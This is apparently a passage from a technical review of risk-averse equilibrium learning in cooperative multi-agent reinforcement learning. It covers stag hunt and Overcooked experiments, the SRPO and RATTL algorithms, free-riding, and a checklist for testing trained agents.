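Exploitability doesn't distinguish the two pairs. The hare hunter has higher retention, although the stag hunter earns more as long as the partner errs less than half the time. Cross-play reveals the stag hunter's weakness only if some of the other agents hunt hare. If every run of an algorithm learns to hunt stag, cross-play among those runs will show no drop in payoff.

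### A stag hunt on a grid

Gonzales and colleagues tested RQRE-OVI, their algorithm for learning an RQE with linear features, on a stag hunt played on a 9 × 9 grid. Hares are next to the starting points and stags are in the corners. An agent picks up an animal by walking over it. When both agents are carrying an animal and stand next to each other, either can trigger an exchange, which has the same payoffs as the one-shot stag hunt. Both then start again with empty hands. An episode lasts 75 steps.

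The experiment compared several values of τ with two baselines: QRE-OVI, which has the same randomness but no caution, and the Nash-based NQ-OVI. After 5,000 episodes, agents with τ of 0.5 or more hunted stag and earned about 60 per episode as a team. Agents with τ of 0.05 or less hunted hare and earned about 20. Both baselines also settled on stag, with returns between these two levels.

The choice of animal doesn't fully explain the gap. Exchanging stags earns the team a reward of 8 and exchanging hares earns 4, so the stag hunters completed about 7.5 exchanges per episode and the hare hunters about 5. Hares are closer to the start, so a competent pair of hare hunters should complete more exchanges than the stag hunters.

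In the noise test, the partner sometimes took a fixed action, such as moving in one direction. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the share that the stag hunters kept fell sharply. But the stag hunters started with three times the return, so they would have to lose more than two-thirds of it to earn less than hare hunters who lost nothing.

### Which way τ runs

The March 2026 preprint by Gonzales and colleagues and the later journal version both define τ as this report does, with higher values meaning more caution. But the journal version's discussion of the experiments describes the agents with low τ as more risk-averse.

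The results fit the second reading, that the experiments use the inverse of τ. By the definition, agents with τ = 0.005 are almost risk-neutral, so they should behave like QRE-OVI's agents, which are exactly risk-neutral. But QRE-OVI's agents hunted stag and the agents with τ = 0.005 hunted hare. Under the second reading, 0.005 corresponds to τ = 200, which is extreme caution, and 1 is the mildest caution tested.

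The one-shot stag hunt allows a rough check. With a KL penalty, entropy and ε = 0.1, an equilibrium in which both players usually hunt stag exists only when τ is below about 3.8. On the inverted scale, the value must be above about 0.26, a threshold between the settings that produced hare (0.05 or less) and those that produced stag (0.5 or more). On the scale as defined, every tested value is below 3.8, so none of the agents would have to hunt hare.

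The experiments probably also invert ε, using it as a temperature although the theory treats it as a precision. Gonzales and colleagues give its value in the grid game as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another. A precision of 0.1 is a temperature of 10, at which an action worth 4 more than another is only about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen. Agents that random could hardly carry stags from the corners several times per episode, so 0.1 must be close to the temperature itself.

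The number of seeds, or separate training runs, is also inconsistent. It is five in the caption of the training curves, but one for all experiments in the appendix. The noise and cross-play tests average over 200 episodes, which shows how much one set of trained agents varies between episodes, but not whether another training run would produce similar agents.

### Noise and cross-play in Overcooked

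Gonzales and colleagues' second environment is a small Overcooked kitchen, where each soup needs three onions and each delivery earns a reward of 20. When paired with the partners they had trained with, QRE-OVI's agents did about as well as RQRE-OVI's, which outperformed NQ-OVI's.

When the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, agents with moderate caution kept 60 to 80% of their return, while NQ-OVI, QRE-OVI and the least cautious agents kept less than 40%. If the pair's work slowed only in proportion to the partner's wasted moves, the pair would keep about 70% of its return. Keeping less than 40% suggests that the partner's errors also disrupted the other cook's work, for instance by blocking the way.

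In cross-play between algorithms, RQRE-OVI's agents received at least as much reward as their NQ-OVI partners in nearly every pairing, and two to three times as much at moderate caution. Gonzales and colleagues treat this as evidence of a more adaptive policy. However, both cooks receive the same reward for each delivery, so any difference between them must come from the smaller rewards for subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot. The comparison therefore shows that the cautious agent did more of these subtasks, but not that the pair delivered more soup. A better test would compare the total return of each unfamiliar pair.

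QRE-OVI did about as well as NQ-OVI in cross-play, which supports their view that caution, rather than randomness, explains the difference.

### Whether the equilibria were unique

Gonzales and colleagues credit the steady coordination of their agents in Overcooked to a unique equilibrium at every stage, but their combination of KL and entropy doesn't guarantee one.

The successful agents in the grid game also fail the condition for other penalties and regularisers, which is ετ > 1/4 for identical players. On the inverted scale, their τ was 1 or 2 and their ε was at most 0.1, so ετ was at most 0.2. This is to be expected, because players hunt stag less than half the time whenever the one-shot stag hunt has a unique RQE. The highest returns in the experiment therefore probably came from settings with several equilibria.

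The consistency may come from the solver instead. If it starts each stage game from the same strategies, it can converge to similar equilibria each time, even when other equilibria exist.

### How caution can increase effort

Qu and colleagues study games in which all players receive the same reward but each is penalized only for its own effort. Every player therefore has a reason to free-ride by leaving the effort to others. They prove two theorems about how caution changes this incentive.

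One result covers games where the reward is a concave quadratic function of the players' total effort, so each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The expected shared reward strictly increases as players become more cautious, up to a limit on τ. Without caution, the two robots in the earlier example stop on average 1/3 short of their target. This average shortfall drops to 1/5 at ετ = 1 and approaches zero as ετ approaches 2.

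The effect depends on the product ετ because more randomness in the partner's force lowers the penalty for assuming a weaker push, so ε and τ each strengthen the other's effect.

Qu and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" theorem, but it covers only the shared reward. Each robot's payoff, excluding the loss from randomness, is −0.111 without caution, −0.100 at ετ = 1, and −0.125 as ετ approaches 2. When ετ is above about 1.7, the robots do worse than risk-neutral ones. Their randomness also lowers each robot's payoff by 0.75ε, while caution raises it by at most 0.011. Cautious robots therefore do better than a pair that plays the Nash equilibrium exactly only if ε is below about 0.015, which requires a τ of around 67 or more to get the full benefit.

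The other theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions, a symmetric reward and the same costs for both players. It measures free-riding by g, the difference between the players' expected effort costs. No RQE has more free-riding than g if

τ > 2(ε log N + V) C² / (ε² g²)

where N is the number of actions, V bounds the range of payoffs, and C is the range of effort costs. The proof compares each player's strategy with the one that maximises its worst-case payoff plus the entropy term. As τ grows, both players must approach that strategy. It is the same for both because the game is symmetric, so their costs must become similar too.

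### An example with one job

In an example from Qu and colleagues, two players each earn 1 if at least one of them does a job, and doing it costs 0.4. When ε = 0.2 and neither player is cautious, there is an equilibrium in which one player, the worker, works 88% of the time and the other, the free-rider, works 20%. If the free-rider becomes cautious, it works more in case the worker stops.

Solving the equilibrium conditions shows that the unequal equilibria disappear at τ ≈ 0.83. The theorem's bound is far looser, because it doesn't rule out even the largest possible difference in costs, 0.4, until τ exceeds 77. At τ = 10, the only equilibrium has both players working 79% of the time.

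| Pair | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Worker and free-rider | 1.38 |
| Two workers | 1.27 |
| Two free-riders | 0.55 |
| Two cautious players, τ = 10 | 1.28 |

Caution lowers the payoff of a pair that trained together from 1.38 to 1.28, because both players often do a job that needs only one. But caution helps when partners change. If we pair workers and free-riders at random, they earn 1.14 on average, since a quarter of the pairs consist of two free-riders. Cautious players have no fixed roles, so they earn 1.28 with any other cautious player.

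### SRPO

Qu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO). It modifies independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each agent runs PPO, a standard single-agent method, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. PPO raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and limits how much each update changes the policy.

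SRPO gives each agent an adversary network that takes the partner's place in training episodes. In each round:

1. The agent plays with its adversary and updates its policy by PPO with an entropy term.
2. The adversary updates its own policy to lower the agent's return, with a penalty of 1/τ times its KL divergence from the real partner's current policy.

The penalty keeps the adversary's behavior close to what the partner might do. Without it, the adversary could sabotage every task, and the agent would learn never to rely on anyone. For large teams, all agents share one policy, and a single adversary replaces a randomly chosen agent in each training episode.

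Qu and colleagues prove that a simpler gradient method converges to the unique RQE of a two-player matrix game if 4ετm > 1 for identical players, where m is a lower bound on every probability in the equilibrium. But m shrinks exponentially as ε falls or τ rises. With two actions per player, no τ satisfies the condition unless ε is above about 2.2 times the payoff range. Without any caution, a QRE is unique once ε is above half that range. So the theorem doesn't explain why SRPO works at the much lower values of ε in the experiments.

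### SRPO's results

SRPO and IPPO were trained with the same number of interactions with the environment. In a modified Overcooked, agents earned a shared reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, and each agent lost 0.2 for moving and 2 for a collision. In all 30 training runs, IPPO produced one agent that worked and one that mostly avoided moving. With τ = 10 and ε = 0.1, SRPO produced agents that both worked, earned more than the IPPO pairs, and did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their own. Free-riding disappeared as Qu and colleagues raised τ, as in the example with one job.

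This environment suits SRPO because the penalties for moving create the free-riding that SRPO is meant to remove. Results were more mixed in Tag, where two chasers pursue a runner. SRPO did slightly worse than IPPO with the partner and runner from training, but its performance fell much less when either changed. Both methods were also trained with four robots in a simulated warehouse. SRPO matched IPPO with that team and delivered more with ten robots, where IPPO's robots collided more often.

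Qu and colleagues also compared SRPO with fictitious co-play, which trains an agent against a varied population of partners. They report that SRPO did substantially better in the modified Overcooked and needed much less computation. They ran this comparison in only one environment, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with IPPO.

In the last task, two language models debated school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Qu and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then paired models of different sizes. A pair scored only if both models' final answers were correct.

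| Pair or partner | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B and 3B | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.6B and 4B | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3B and 4B | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.6B with an untrained Llama model (0.6B's accuracy only) | 58.8% | 67.3% |

SRPO was ahead in all six pairings of Qwen models, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. When one model started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, SRPO's debates more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong. The confidence intervals reflect variation across five repeated evaluations, not across training runs, so the size of the gain could differ in a new training run. This task also used ε = 0, which the theorem on free-riding doesn't cover.

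### When caution undermines cooperation

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about caution in *The Price of Paranoia*. They study a repeated stag hunt with no states, in which a cautious hunter values stag at its average payoff minus β times the payoff's standard deviation. Hare always gives the same payoff, so caution lowers only the value of stag.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4 and 2, a hunter with β = 0.5 prefers stag only if the partner hunts it more than 72% of the time, up from 50% without caution. The formula that Ganguly and colleagues print gives a smaller increase because it divides by the range of stag's payoffs one time too many. They conclude that caution about returns makes cooperation easier to lose.

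They also argue that learning itself destroys cooperation, because each agent's exploration looks to the other like a refusal to cooperate. But their formula doesn't establish this collapse, because the probability of hunting stag approaches the critical level from above without ever crossing it.

The proposed remedy, RATTL, changes the learning updates but not the returns. When the agent hunts stag, RATTL multiplies the update by 1/(1 + βv), where v is the variance of the partner's recent choices. At β = 1, this factor is between 0.8 and 1, so the agent reacts slightly less to the result of a stag hunt when its partner is unpredictable.

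Ganguly and colleagues claim that this lowers the level of partner cooperation at which an agent learns to hunt stag. Whether it does depends on the baseline, the reward with which the agent compares each result. If the baseline equals the agent's current average reward, the average update still favours stag exactly when stag pays more than hare, so RATTL changes only the speed of learning. RATTL helps stag at the critical level only if the baseline is above the payoff for hare, for example because it reflects higher past rewards.

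Ganguly and colleagues' experiments are inconclusive. In the main one, an agent with β = 1 hunted stag more than 92% of the time, while one with β = −1 mostly hunted hare. But the partner drew a new random strategy at every step and never learned, so this doesn't test two agents learning together. In a second experiment, agents with β = 1 were among the worst. Their cooperation fell to about 50% under heavy noise, while agents with β = −1 stayed above 90%. The researchers call β = 1 risk-seeking in the first experiment and risk-averse in the second. They may have applied β to the returns rather than the updates in the second, which would explain the reversal, but they don't say.

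### Why the two papers disagree

In a game without states, a stag hunter's return varies only with the partner's choice, so both papers model caution about the partner. The kind of risk therefore doesn't explain their disagreement. The entropic risk measure that Qu and colleagues use has the same effect in the stag hunt. At τ = 1, a hunter prefers stag only if the partner hunts it more than 88% of the time.

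Learning dynamics don't explain it either. They can determine which equilibrium agents reach, and RATTL is an attempt to influence that. But caution makes stag less attractive even to a hunter who has finished learning, and Qu and colleagues' theorems are also about equilibria.

The difference arises because the players' efforts are complements in the stag hunt but substitutes in the game with one job. In the stag hunt, hunting stag gains 4q − 2 over hunting hare if the partner hunts stag with probability q, so a player who expects less from its partner contributes less. In the game with one job, working gains 0.6 − q if the partner works with probability q, so a player who expects less from its partner contributes more. The robots' efforts are also substitutes, because each extra push adds less when the other robot pushes hard.

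The stag hunt satisfies the assumptions of the theorem on free-riding. We can write it as a shared reward of 6 if both players hunt stag and 2 otherwise, with 2 subtracted from the payoff of each player who hunts stag. The theorem correctly implies that very cautious players contribute almost equally, but they do this by both hunting hare, so there is no free-riding and almost no cooperation.

This also fits the grid experiment of Gonzales and colleagues. Once we invert their τ, the most cautious agents are the ones that hunted hare. Caution is more promising in a kitchen where one cook can take over the other's work than in one where each cook can reach only half the equipment. Before training, designers can check which kind of game they have by asking whether an agent's effort becomes more or less valuable when its partner contributes less.

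### A testing procedure and signs of failure

The following checks use little beyond the trained agents and a simulator.

1. Train several runs at each setting, including some without caution. Agents with the least caution should behave like risk-neutral ones. If they behave like the most cautious agents instead, the code may use the inverse of τ.
2. Measure exploitability in the adjusted game. If it is large, the agents haven't reached an equilibrium, and the remaining tests say little about the choice of ε and τ.
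3. Compare the return with the best guaranteed payoff, such as what an agent earns by always hunting hare. A return close to that level, when risk-neutral agents earn much more, is a sign of retreat to safe, low-value play. Lowering τ may restore cooperation, but it can also bring back several equilibria.
4. Add noise to the partner's actions and plot the actual returns next to the retention. An agent with 100% retention may still earn less at every realistic noise level than one that loses a third of its return. Use several kinds of error, since an agent may cope with random moves but not with a partner who stops working.
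5. Pair agents from different runs and algorithms, and arrange the total returns in a grid with one row and one column per agent. High returns on the diagonal blocks, where partners trained together, and low returns elsewhere suggest habits that only those partners share. A checkerboard pattern suggests free-riding, because returns collapse whenever two free-riders meet.
6. Record each agent's effort and subtasks as well as the team's return. A large difference in effort within a pair can reveal free-riding even if the pair does well. Equal effort is not enough either, because both agents may be doing almost nothing.
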